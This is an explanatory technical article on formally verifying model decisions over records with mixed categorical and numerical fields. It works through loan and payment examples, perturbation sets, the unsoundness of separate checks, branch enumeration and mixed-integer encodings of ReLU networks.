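# Verifying Decisions over Mixed Categorical and Numerical Inputs

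## What it means to verify a decision on a record

Formal verification uses a computer program to prove that a machine-learning model's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the first attempts on neural networks to the early 2000s, when most of the interest came from aviation. The field grew quickly after 2014, once researchers had found that a tiny change to a correctly classified picture could make a network misclassify it. Pictures have been the usual test material since then.

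Many decisions about people start from a record, which is one input to a decision and has both categorical and numerical fields. A categorical field, such as employment type, takes its value from a finite list with no built-in distance between values. Income is a numerical field. Records contain misread entries, outdated entries and answers that are not fully honest, so it matters whether the decision would have been the same if the record had been slightly different.

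### One loan application, tested and verified

In this invented example, a model decides whether to approve a loan application that has four fields. The applicant is salaried (the other options are self-employed, temporary and unemployed), rents a home (the other options are owning one and living with family), earns £42,000 a year and has a debt ratio of 0.30, meaning that 30% of income goes to debt payments. The model consists of two small decision trees. In each tree, the answers to yes-or-no questions about the record lead to a leaf, an endpoint that carries a number of points. The model adds the points from both trees and approves the loan if the total is above zero.

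| Tree | Records that reach the leaf | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | temporary or unemployed | −3 |
| A | salaried or self-employed, renting | +1 |
| A | salaried or self-employed, owning or living with family | +3 |
| B | debt ratio above 0.35 | −4 |
| B | debt ratio up to 0.35, income above £40,000 | +2 |
| B | debt ratio up to 0.35, income up to £40,000, living with family | −2 |
| B | debt ratio up to 0.35, income up to £40,000, renting or owning | +1 |

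This application collects 1 point from tree A and 2 from tree B, so the model approves it.

Now suppose the bank does not fully trust the form. The income comes from a single payslip, and the true figure could be anywhere from £38,000 to £46,000. The debt ratio could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.34, and the housing entry is old, so any of the three values might be right. Testing means running the model on some of the possible records and looking for a refusal. If none turns up, the tester still can't be certain about the records not tried. Real ensembles have hundreds of trees and can contain very thin leaves. A tester who tries debt ratios from 0.25 upwards in steps of 0.01 would miss a leaf that covers only ratios between 0.312 and 0.314.

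Checking every record would still be feasible here. With income in whole pounds and the ratio to three decimals, the range holds about 2.2 million records, and a model that takes a millisecond per record would get through them in under forty minutes. But six numerical fields of a thousand values each give 10<sup>18</sup> records, which would take the same model more than 30 million years. Verification avoids checking records one by one by reasoning about whole regions. Tree B treats every income above £40,000 alike, so one check covers both £40,001 and £46,000.

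*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference using the smallest change that flips a decision. An attack, which is a test that searches for a flip, can only show that this change is *at most* some value, while verification shows that it is *at least* some value. Suppose the debt ratio is 0.30 and everything else in the application stays fixed. A tester who sees a refusal at 0.40 knows that a rise of 0.10 is enough to lose the loan, while a proof that covers all ratios up to 0.34 shows that a rise of 0.04 or less cannot change the decision. The smallest rise that loses the loan is just over 0.05, because tree B has its threshold at 0.35.

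### The formal question

Write x for the observed record, f(x) for the model's decision on it, and S(x) for the perturbation set: all the records that a proof must cover around, or instead of, the observed one. The basic question is then

for every x′ in S(x), does f(x′) = f(x)?

Sometimes the bank wants every decision in the set to obey a rule, for example that nobody with a debt ratio above 0.35 gets a loan, rather than to be the same. Verification then checks whether a safety predicate P(x′, f(x′)) holds for every x′ in the set. Leofante and colleagues express both requirements as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. They also describe an equivalence property, which requires two networks to agree on every allowed input. A bank could require this before replacing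 an old scoring model with a new one.

A property is local when it concerns a region around one record, as with this applicant's uncertain income. It is global when it covers every possible record. "No unemployed applicant gets a loan" is a global property, and it holds for the two trees above because, when the applicant is unemployed, tree A gives −3 and tree B gives at most +2, so the total is below zero whatever the other fields contain. Local proofs are usually easier to obtain, but each one covers only one applicant. Researchers therefore often summarise local results as certified accuracy, the share of test records that the model classifies correctly and a verifier also certifies at a given size of change.

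### Proved, refuted or unknown

For the uncertain application, with employment fixed as salaried, the proof has three cases. If the applicant rents, tree A gives 1 point and tree B gives at least 1. If the applicant is an owner, tree A gives 3 and tree B gives at least 1. If the applicant lives with family, tree A gives 3 and tree B gives at least −2, so the total is at least 1. The model therefore approves every record in the set, and the verifier can report the property as proved. The result is a certificate, which guarantees that one decision holds over its whole perturbation set. The guarantee here is certain, while other methods give one at a stated level of confidence. A certificate does not show that the decision is right, because if the model were wrong to approve this applicant, the proof would establish only that it is wrong across the whole set.

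If the employment type can also vary, the property no longer holds. Changing "salaried" to "temporary" in the original form gives a score of −3 + 2 = −1, which is a refusal, so the altered form is a counterexample.

The remaining outcome, unknown, comes from a verifier that takes a shortcut. For the earlier set with employment fixed, suppose the program finds the lowest reachable leaf in each tree separately and adds the two. The lowest leaf is +1 in tree A, for renters, and −2 in tree B, for people living with family. The sum is −1, so the program cannot prove approval. It has no counterexample either, because the form does not let anyone be a renter and live with family at once. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier method for tree ensembles that combines the bounds of the individual trees in this way. The method is fast but fails to prove some true properties.

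A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a decision as safe when an allowed change makes it unsafe. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a real counterexample. The shortcut above is sound but incomplete. In practice, even a complete verifier can return "unknown" when it reaches its time limit.

The field's annual competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gives nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, so one error cancels fifteen correct results (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it, whereas a proof over infinitely many inputs can't be checked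 so quickly.

Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earned its points, but the organisers no longer used it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

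### Two kinds of model

A feed-forward neural network passes numbers through successive layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a simple function to the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Because the network takes only numbers as input, categories are usually one-hot encoded, so a category with k possible values becomes k columns, exactly one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The loan application becomes nine inputs: four columns for employment, three for housing, and one each for income and debt ratio.

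One unit might take income in tens of thousands of pounds, subtract ten times the debt ratio, and subtract 2 more if the "temporary" column is 1. For the applicant, the sum is 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2, so the unit outputs 1.2. With temporary employment, the sum is −0.8 and the unit outputs zero. Once the on and off units are fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, but verification is difficult because different records in the perturbation set can switch different units.

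A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees, as the loan model does with two. A random forest trains each tree independently on a random sample of the data and averages their outputs. In gradient boosting, which XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost implement, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Every question in a tree splits the range of one field, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. The tree's output is constant inside each box and jumps at the edges.

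Boosted trees were the most accurate predictors on tables for about two decades, but they have been overtaken by tabular foundation models. These models are large networks that read the labelled rows of a new table and predict the unlabelled ones without further training. In June 2025, *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, still described boosted trees as strong contenders and found foundation models best on smaller datasets. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) report in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* that the strongest foundation models rank well ahead of tuned and ensembled boosted trees, both on TabArena and on a broader benchmark, BeyondArena. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced BeyondArena, had found in June that trees and conventional deep networks were still ahead on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the model must predict for customers, hospitals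 or countries absent from its training data. It tested an older generation of foundation models, so that lead may not have lasted.

Trees remain common largely because they are fast and run on cheap hardware. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, start from a fraud scorer that must answer in under 2 milliseconds. In their tests on 153 datasets, CatBoost took 1.2 milliseconds on one ordinary processor core, while four foundation models took between 151 and 1,275 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. The best of the four was clearly more accurate, with an AUC (a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.908 against CatBoost's 0.876, although CatBoost was not tuned for each dataset, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is. They then trained an XGBoost model to imitate the foundation model. It reached 0.882 in 1.9 milliseconds, so a tree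 ensemble can bring some of the foundation model's advantage into production.

Foundation models are getting faster, at least when they score many rows at once. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that the median time for 1,000 rows ranges from under 0.1 to over 8 seconds among the ten best entries on TabArena. But *TabDPT-Turbo* (2026) still lists random forests and CatBoost among the models with the best accuracy for a given amount of compute.

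The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of reported AI uses and transformers, the architecture behind most foundation models, made up 10%. These shares may well have changed since, but banks replace scoring models slowly, so a method that could verify only neural networks would probably miss a large share of the models lenders use.

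### Why exact answers can take so long

The two-tree model has twelve combinations of leaves, which a person can check by hand. Tanna and colleagues' ensembles had 300 trees of depth 6, so each tree had up to 64 leaves and each ensemble had up to 64<sup>300</sup> combinations. This number has more than 500 digits and equals 2<sup>1800</sup>, the number of on-off patterns in a network with 1,800 ReLU units. Most of the combinations are impossible, like the renter who lives with family. Good algorithms discard many of these at once, but no known algorithm does so efficiently in every case.

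Computer scientists call exact verification NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for everything in NP. Chen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the search for a counterexample is both in NP and NP-hard for ReLU networks and for tree ensembles (a single tree is easy). No quick method exists unless P = NP, which was still an open question on 24 November 2026. On that date, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the odds against P = NP at 96%. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many practical instances are far easier. It also doesn't mean that the running time must grow exponentially. The Exponential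 Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, would have implied exponential growth for the standard NP-hard problems, but Aaronson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted it.

### Why methods for images transfer badly

A typical competition instance consists of a picture of a handwritten digit, a network that classifies it and a threshold ε. The verifier must prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to ε. This works because all pixels measure the same thing on the same scale, brightness tends to vary smoothly across a picture, and a small change to every pixel leaves the digit looking the same to a person.

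None of that applies to the loan application. In raw units, ε = 0.05 allows income to change by five pence and the debt ratio to change from 0.30 to 0.35, a sixth of its value. Dividing each column by its standard deviation makes the two numbers comparable, but a standard deviation measures how much applicants differ, which has little to do with how inaccurate a payslip can be.

Distance works even less well for categorical fields than for numerical ones. If employment type is one-hot encoded, a region of radius ε below 1 around a record contains no other employment type, only fractional mixtures that could not appear on a form. At ε = 1 the region contains all four types, but also an applicant who has every type at once and one who has none. Whole-number codes are no better as a measure of distance. Qu and colleagues' model numbers its categories alphabetically, which is reasonable for prediction,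 but a verifier that measured distance on those codes would put salaried one step from self-employed and three steps from unemployed because of how the words are spelled.

A digit classifier should ignore small changes to the pixels, but a lender may have good reason to decide differently once a salaried applicant becomes unemployed. In that case, proving that the model's decision stays the same would reveal a fault. The algorithms also need reworking for trees. Efficient network verifiers mostly put simple bounds on each unit's response and carry those bounds forward through the layers. A tree has no such units, since its output stays constant within each region of inputs and jumps between regions, and Chen and colleagues conclude that existing network techniques cannot be applied to it directly. For either kind of model, someone has to decide field by field which changes the proof should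 cover, usually by limiting the number of changed categories separately from the size of the numerical shifts.

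## Which changes count, and why categories and numbers must be checked together

The right perturbation set depends on how the record could have gone wrong. An outdated payslip, an applicant who overstates their income and a data feed that attaches the wrong source label each produce different errors. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested credit models on data from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, and let simulated attackers alter only the fields that an applicant controls. Training a model against one gradient-based attack, which uses the model's slopes to find damaging changes, made it resist similar attacks but protected it much less against random corruption of the fields. A certificate likewise covers only the records in its perturbation set.

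### Tolerances, limits and constraints

The simplest way to specify the allowed values of a numerical field is a range, such as the £38,000 to £46,000 that the bank allowed for income in the loan example. Many verifiers instead rescale all the numerical fields and apply one radius ε to them together. The set then contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖₂ is straight-line distance.

Errors differ in size from field to field, so a single radius, though convenient, fits some fields poorly. In their paper on *CAGE*, a method for checking the actions of AI agents, Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) found that the 95th-percentile error in one rescaled field of card-payment data was 2.9 times that in another. They then compared sets of different shapes on a rule with six numerical fields, adjusting each set to cover 95% of the errors. The rate of certified approvals was 45% with a single radius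 and 62% with a separate radius for each field. The single radius had to be large enough for the noisiest fields, so it also covered errors that hardly ever happen in the precise fields.

For categorical fields, a common choice is to limit how many of them may change, whatever the new values are. This count is known as the ℓ0 distance. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, consider it well suited to tables, where fields have different types and scales. Write s for the categorical part of a record and x for the numerical part. The joint budget (d, ε) then gives the set

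B(s, x) = {(s′, x′) : s′ differs from s in at most d fields, and ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε}.

With d = 1, the salaried renter in the loan example could have one of three other employment types or one of two other housing types, but not both.

Some categories have an order, such as highest degree or credit grade. For these, the set of allowed changes can limit the number of steps, so that a grade of B might really be A or C but not F. Some other fields can't change at all, and some can change in only one direction. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, study whether people refused by a model could ever get approved through changes open to them. In their small invented dataset, two fields record whether a person has applied before and whether they are 60 or over, and both can change only from no to yes. Someone with two noes can reach all four combinations, including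 their own, but someone with two yeses can't change either answer. The most accurate model for this dataset refuses exactly the people with two yeses, so 42 of the 150 people can do nothing to get a loan.

Fields can also depend on one another. In an example from Kothari and colleagues, an applicant whose account history grows by two years must also be two years older. *TabularBench* (2024) points out that in credit scoring the lender computes some fields from others, so an applicant who changes one entry may change several columns without knowing it.

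The debt ratio is such a field. Suppose the bank knows that the applicant pays exactly £12,600 a year towards debts. The ratio is then 12,600 divided by income, and it runs from 0.274 at £46,000 to 0.332 at £38,000. If the bank ignores this link and lets the ratio vary freely up to 0.36, a verifier will find a refusal, because tree B's threshold is 0.35. But a ratio of 0.36 would require an income of £35,000, which is outside the allowed range, so no real application could have that ratio.

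Forgetting a constraint makes the set of records too large. Any proof over the larger set is still valid, though the verifier may return impossible counterexamples. Leaving out records that could occur is more dangerous, because the verifier can then prove a decision stable when a plausible error would reverse it.

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) write these rules in a small formal language. A rule can make a field immutable, restrict its range or type, or relate it arithmetically to other fields. For their version of the Lending Club data, they made the 19 fields that the platform controls immutable and wrote 10 relations, seven of them non-linear. A verifier that accepts only linear constraints may have to replace the non-linear relations with a looser linear approximation.

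Constraints also make testing harder, and a weak attack can make a model look very robust. In Simonetto and colleagues' experiments, one network's accuracy on the loan data stayed at 68.3% under two older attacks. Their new attack, which adapts its step size and repairs each altered record to fit the relations between fields, cut the accuracy to 0.2%.

### Giving each change a price

Counting changed fields gives a new email address and a stolen bank card equal weight, even though they are not equally easy to obtain. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) propose limiting the cost of the changes to the attacker instead. In their example, a fraud detector uses the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone costs the attacker money, whether or not the two count as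 "close". The cost can depend on the direction of the change, and the costs of several changes add up.

The defender needs only a lower bound on each price, because a proof that covers every change the attacker could afford at low prices also covers every change they could afford at higher ones. The attacker's budget can also grow with the reward, since a criminal who stands to gain $2,000 from a payment can spend more on disguising it than one who stands to gain $200.

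Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, write the prices for each categorical field as a matrix, with a row for each current value and a column for each new one. Keeping the same value costs nothing, and an impossible change has an infinite price. The total cost of turning record x into x′ is

c(x, x′) = C₁(x₁, x₁′) + C₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + Cₘ(xₘ, xₘ′),

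and the perturbation set contains every record whose total cost is within the budget. If every change costs 1 and the budget is d, this reduces to the ℓ0 limit.

They took their prices from online shops, darknet markets and their own estimates:

| Change | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| Report a different device type | $0.10 |
| Buy a Yahoo email address | $0.12 |
| Buy a fake payslip | $10 |
| Buy a stolen Visa or Mastercard | $20 |
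| Buy a stolen American Express card | $25 |
| Get an EarthLink address, which requires an internet subscription | $50 |

In the card-payment data, $21 would buy a stolen Visa card, a Yahoo address and a different device type, but not an American Express card. Even with a budget of $10, too small for any stolen card, the attacker reduced a random forest's accuracy from 83.6% to 48.0%.

The researchers fit numbers into this scheme by sorting each numerical field's values into ten bins and treating the bins as categories. This loses some detail, and a tiny error can move a value into a different bin, which counts as a full change.

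### Why one distance over all columns fails

One way to avoid these choices is to one-hot encode the categories and measure one distance over all the columns. Simonetto and colleagues do this in their experiments, where a single Euclidean budget of 0.5 covers both numerical and categorical fields.

Suppose every numerical field runs from 0 to 1. Changing one category alters two one-hot columns by 1 each, so the record moves by √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. A budget of 0.5 therefore covers only numerical errors.

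Raising the budget to √2 allows one category to change, but it also allows two numerical fields to move from one end of their range to the other when the categories stay the same. A changed category uses the whole budget and leaves none for numerical error. The bank probably wants to allow one wrong category together with numerical errors of up to 0.10, and no single radius can describe that set.

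A plain distance also makes every change of category equally large, so it can't represent an order among categories or rule out an impossible change. The price matrices of Kireev and colleagues (2023) can be written as a distance over one-hot columns, but the column weights then depend on the current category. The set of allowed inputs also needs a rule that exactly one column per field equals 1.

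### Two passed checks and an unsafe record

Delattre, Wang and Cao prove that checking numerical and categorical changes separately is unsound, even though the joint budget keeps the two kinds of change apart. The bank therefore can't rely on one proof that the decision stays the same under every allowed numerical error and another that it stays the same under every allowed change of category to approve the application.

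In the paper's example, an AI agent plans to approve a payment after receiving a risk score of 0.46. The record lists the score's source as a credit check, for which the highest acceptable score is q = 0.60. If the score actually came from a sanctions screen, the limit would be lower by Δ = 0.08, at 0.52. The source label might be out of date, and the score might have drifted by up to ε = 0.10.

- **Only the number changes.** The highest possible score is 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56, which is within the credit-check limit of 0.60.
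- **Only the category changes.** The score is still 0.46, which is within the sanctions limit of 0.52.
- **Both change.** The score can reach 0.56, which is above the sanctions limit of 0.52, so the payment is unsafe.

This one case proves the theorem that separate certificates for the numbers and the categories do not together imply safety over the joint set. On a grid with a row for each source and a column for each score, the numerical proof covers one row and the categorical proof covers one column, leaving most of the grid uncovered.

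The same rule shows which scores fall into the gap. For a score x, the numerical check passes if x + ε ≤ q, which means x ≤ q − ε. The categorical check passes if x ≤ q − Δ. The joint set contains an unsafe record if x + ε > q − Δ, which means x > q − Δ − ε. All three conditions hold when x lies in the interval

(q − Δ − ε, min(q − ε, q − Δ)].

If q − ε is the smaller of the two upper ends, the interval's length is (q − ε) − (q − Δ − ε) = Δ, and if q − Δ is smaller, the length is ε. The length is therefore min(Δ, ε), which is positive whenever Δ and ε are both positive. In the example, the interval is (0.42, 0.50], which has length 0.08.

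| Observed score, labelled "credit check" | Numbers alone | Categories alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.42 | safe | safe | safe |
| above 0.42, up to 0.50 | safe | safe | **unsafe** |
| above 0.50, up to 0.52 | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| above 0.52, up to 0.60 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

How often this matters depends on how many records lie near the limit. Delattre, Wang and Cao applied an invented rule of this kind to real card payments, with ε = 0.10, and found that 1.1% of records fell into the gap when Δ was 0.02. The share rose to 4.0% at Δ = 0.15 and was still 4.0% at Δ = 0.30. This matches the formula, in which the gap's length stops growing once Δ exceeds ε.

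Some real rules have limits that depend on a category. The same researchers took French income ceilings for a subsidised housing scheme from OpenFisca, an open-source project that writes legislation as code. The ceilings differ between geographical zones by €5,029 to €34,543, depending on the zones and household size. Of 20,000 generated cases, 1,773 passed both separate checks but failed the joint one.

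*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the vote share.

### When separate results add up

In the payment example, the margin, or distance between the score and its limit, is 0.60 − 0.46 = 0.14 for the observed record. The numerical error can reduce this margin by up to 0.10, and the wrong label can reduce it by up to 0.08. Each separate check passes because it compares only one of these reductions with the full margin, but together they total 0.18, which is more than the margin.

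The bank can fix this by having each check report how much margin could be lost, instead of only "safe" or "unsafe", then adding the losses and comparing the total with the margin. The result is sound when each field's contribution to the score doesn't depend on the values of the other fields. A traditional credit scorecard works like this, and so does logistic regression before it converts its total into a probability, provided the model has no terms that combine fields.

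For such a model, the sum is also exact if every field can take its worst value at the same time. If all changes share a budget, such as $21, the sum is still sound but may be too pessimistic, because the attacker might not be able to afford the worst change to every field at once.

Adding losses can fail when fields interact. Suppose the bank in the earlier two-tree loan model becomes stricter and approves only totals above 1. The applicant's true income may be £38,000, and they may actually live with family.

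| Version of the record | Tree A | Tree B | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| renting, £42,000 | +1 | +2 | 3 | approve |
| renting, £38,000 | +1 | +1 | 2 | approve |
| living with family, £42,000 | +3 | +2 | 5 | approve |
| living with family, £38,000 | +3 | −2 | 1 | refuse |

Separately, the lower income reduces the total by 1 point and the change of housing raises it by 2. Together, they reduce the total to 1, because tree B penalises living with family only when the income is low. Adding the worst losses from the separate changes gives 1 + 0 = 1, which would wrongly suggest that the total can't fall below 2.

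A safe version of the sum has to measure one of the losses under all the values that the other fields could take. Let m(s, x) be the margin. The total loss then splits into two steps:

m(s, x) − m(s′, x′) = [m(s, x) − m(s, x′)] + [m(s, x′) − m(s′, x′)].

The numbers change first, to x′, and then the categories change while the numbers stay at x′. A bound on how much changing the categories can lower the score must therefore hold at every allowed x′, not just at the observed x. In the loan example, moving in with family gains 2 points at £42,000 but loses 1 point at £38,000. The correct sum of losses is 1 + 1 = 2, which lowers the total from 3 to 1 and correctly indicates that the loan could be refused.

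Another option is to design the model so that each field affects only one part of it. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide the fields into groups, train a separate small model on each group and let the models vote. Because each field belongs to only one group, changing it can affect only one vote. Suppose 11 models vote 9 to 2 for approval. Changing three fields can flip at most three votes, so approval still wins by at least 6 to 5, but a fourth change could reverse the decision. The guarantee holds for both categories and numbers, however large the changes are, and the method needs no randomness.

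On Weather, one of the tabular datasets, the median guarantee covered four changed fields, versus one for the best earlier method. But a small drift in every numerical field could affect nearly every model at once, so the count alone doesn't certify a joint budget (d, ε). Certifying one would require counting the votes that numerical drift could flip, then adding up to d more for the changed categories. The design also prevents any small model from learning interactions between fields in different groups, and such interactions could be useful in lending.

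### Checking every combination of categories

When a model's fields do interact, the most direct remedy is to list every allowed combination of categories, called a branch, and verify the numbers within each one. The payment example has two branches. The credit-check branch passes because 0.56 ≤ 0.60, but the sanctions branch fails because 0.56 > 0.52. The bank approves only if every branch passes.

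The branches cover every allowed change, because the joint set is exactly the union of the numerical regions attached to each combination. The whole procedure is therefore sound if the numerical test is sound, and exact if the test is exact. A statistical test needs a stricter error limit per branch, because each branch adds another chance of error. To keep the total risk within 0.1% over 73 branches, a simple method divides it equally, allowing each branch a risk of about 0.0014%.

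Within a branch, the numerical test can be very cheap. Suppose the rule approves a record when w·x ≤ b, where w·x is a weighted sum of the numerical fields. The worst shift of size ε points in the direction of w and raises the sum by ε‖w‖₂, so the rule holds everywhere in the region exactly when

w·x + ε‖w‖₂ ≤ b.

For example, suppose the rule is 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 4, with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.4 and ε = 0.10. The weighted sum is 3.1 and the length of w = (3, 4) is 5, so the worst case is 3.1 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.6. This is below 4, so the branch passes. If each field has its own tolerance εᵢ instead, the extra term is the sum of |wᵢ|εᵢ. Neural networks and tree ensembles need a proper verifier at this step, which can take far longer.

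The number of branches is easy to calculate. With m categorical fields of k values each, there are C(m, j) ways to choose which j fields change, and each of them has k − 1 new values. Allowing up to d changes gives

N = Σ C(m, j)(k − 1)ʲ, for j from 0 to d.

For 8 fields with 10 possible values each, d = 1 gives 1 + 8 × 9 = 73 branches. Allowing a second change adds 28 × 81 = 2,268 branches, and allowing a third adds 56 × 729 = 40,824.

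| Changed categories allowed | Branches | Time at one second per branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 73 seconds |
| 2 | 2,341 | 39 minutes |
| 3 | 43,165 | 12 hours |
| all 8 | 100,000,000 | over 3 years |

A bank reviewing a few disputed loans could wait 39 minutes for each, but a fraud system that must answer in milliseconds could not. The fraud system could still use enumeration with a simple rule, since even 43,165 branches take less than half a second at 10 microseconds each. The *CAGE* experiments had 8 to 18 branches at d = 1 and 24 to 109 at d = 2, and Delattre and colleagues put the practical limit for their system at about two changes.

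Constraints reduce the work by removing impossible combinations, and any field the decision doesn't use can be left out. But some fields, such as merchant code or postcode area, can have very long lists of values. If each of the 8 fields had 1,000 values, two changes would produce about 28 million branches. Enumeration also needs a complete list of values, so it can't cover merchants added later unless the model treats all unknown merchants alike.

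Adding branches as a precaution also makes approval harder, because the decision has to hold in every branch. When Delattre and colleagues added eight category combinations that none of their simulated faults could produce, the share of robustly safe decisions that the gate approved fell from 17.2% to 0.2%.

If the numerical fields also have only a few possible values, a program can list every reachable record in full, and no verifier is needed. Kothari and colleagues ask a solver for one reachable record, add a constraint that excludes it, and repeat until none remain. They then run the model on every record. This works even if the model is a black box, and the same list can be used for any number of models. If the program stops early, an approval on the list still proves that the applicant has a way to get the loan, but a list of refusals doesn't prove that there is none, because the model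 might approve a record that was never listed.

When the list of combinations is too long, the verifier has to treat the categories as unknowns and rule out many combinations with one argument. For instance, if tree A gives at least 1 point to everyone who is salaried or self-employed, a single bound covers both employment types and all three kinds of housing.

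## Encoding neural networks as mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) treats the categories as unknowns in this way, since it is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The verifier writes the network, the allowed records and the decision as constraints, and a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi searches for the allowed record with the lowest score. If even that record is approved, the solver has proved the decision for the whole perturbation set. Otherwise, the record is a counterexample.

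### From network to constraints

Each unit of the network gets two variables, t for its weighted sum and h for its output. The weighted sum is linear, so it can be described by the single equality t = w·a + b, where a holds the outputs of the previous layer, w holds the weights and b is a constant.

The output h = max(0, t) has a kink at zero, so no single linear equation describes it. The usual remedy, which Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, write out in full, is the big-M encoding. It adds a binary variable q, equal to 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and four inequalities:

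h ≥ 0
h ≥ t
h ≤ Mq
h ≤ t + M(1 − q)

M is a constant at least as large as any absolute value t can take. With q = 1, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ t, which together with the second gives h = t. With q = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the first gives h = 0. In each case, M makes the other upper bound on h too loose to matter.

The k one-hot columns of a categorical field become binary variables with z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ = 1, and each numerical field gets a lower and an upper limit. In each categorical field, the column for the observed value is 1 if the category stays the same and 0 if it changes. The sum of (1 − column) over these fields therefore counts the changed categories, and the program can require it to be at most d. To count some changes more than others, the program can multiply each column by a weight for switching to that value and limit the total. A limit on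 Euclidean distance is quadratic. Some solvers accept quadratic constraints, but a strictly linear program has to use a separate range for each field or an approximation instead.

The solver minimises the margin, which is the score of the current decision minus the score of the alternative. A positive minimum proves that the current decision outscores the alternative on every input the program allows. With more than two possible decisions, the verifier solves one such program for each alternative.

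### A network with one unit

Suppose x is a rescaled debt figure and z is 0 for a salaried applicant and 1 for a temporary worker. (With only two values, one column is enough.) The network computes

h = ReLU(x + 0.2z − 0.6), score = 0.15 − h,

and the bank approves if the score is positive. The observed record has x = 0.5 and z = 0. The number may be off by 0.1 in either direction, and the category may be wrong.

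| Allowed change | Worst record | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x = 0.5, z = 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| number only | x = 0.6, z = 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| category only | x = 0.5, z = 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| both | x = 0.6, z = 1 | 0.20 | **−0.05** |

The joint check fails even though both separate checks pass. As in the two-tree loan model, adding the separate losses (here 0 and 0.10) would not have revealed the failure, because the sum leaves an apparent margin of 0.05. For a salaried applicant, the unit is off over the whole range of x. Changing the category turns the unit on, and any increase in x then lowers the score.

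The MILP catches this because it varies both fields at once. The weighted sum t lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so M = 0.2 is large enough, and the program is to minimise 0.15 − h subject to

0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6, z ∈ {0, 1}, q ∈ {0, 1}
t = x + 0.2z − 0.6
h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ 0.2q, h ≤ t + 0.2(1 − q).

The solver returns −0.05, with x = 0.6 and z = 1 as the counterexample.

### Branch and bound

Trying every setting of the binary variables would take too long in a real network. A MILP solver first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve, and its minimum is never higher than the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the proof is complete. If it isn't, the solver picks a binary variable that came out as a fraction, makes one copy of the problem with that variable set to 0 and another with it set to 1, and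 repeats these steps on both. It discards any copy whose relaxed minimum is positive. The search ends when no copies remain or when one of them yields a real record with a score of zero or less.

The running time depends heavily on how tightly the range of each unit is bounded. If the score in the example were 0.25 − h, the worst case would be 0.05 and the bank's decision would be stable. With M = 0.2, the relaxed problem gives exactly 0.05 and the proof needs no branching. With a cruder estimate of the range, M = 1, the relaxed problem can set q = 0.6, which allows h = 0.6 and gives a score of −0.35, so the solver has to branch. The lowest score is 0.25 with q = 0 and 0.05 with q = 1, so the proof still succeeds, but it requires two more linear programs. In a network with hundreds of such units, the extra branches can multiply until the solver runs out of time.

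Good ranges also remove some of the binary variables. A unit whose weighted sum can't change sign is *stable*, meaning it is always on or always off, so a single linear equation describes it. Only unstable units need a q. Verifiers therefore do a lot of computation to find good ranges before they start to branch.

For mixed records, the rule that the columns of a categorical field sum to 1 narrows the range of inputs a unit can receive. Suppose a first-layer unit has weights 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.6 on four employment types. If the verifier treats the four columns as independent, their contribution ranges from −0.9 to 0.9. Exactly one column is 1, so the true range is −0.6 to 0.5.

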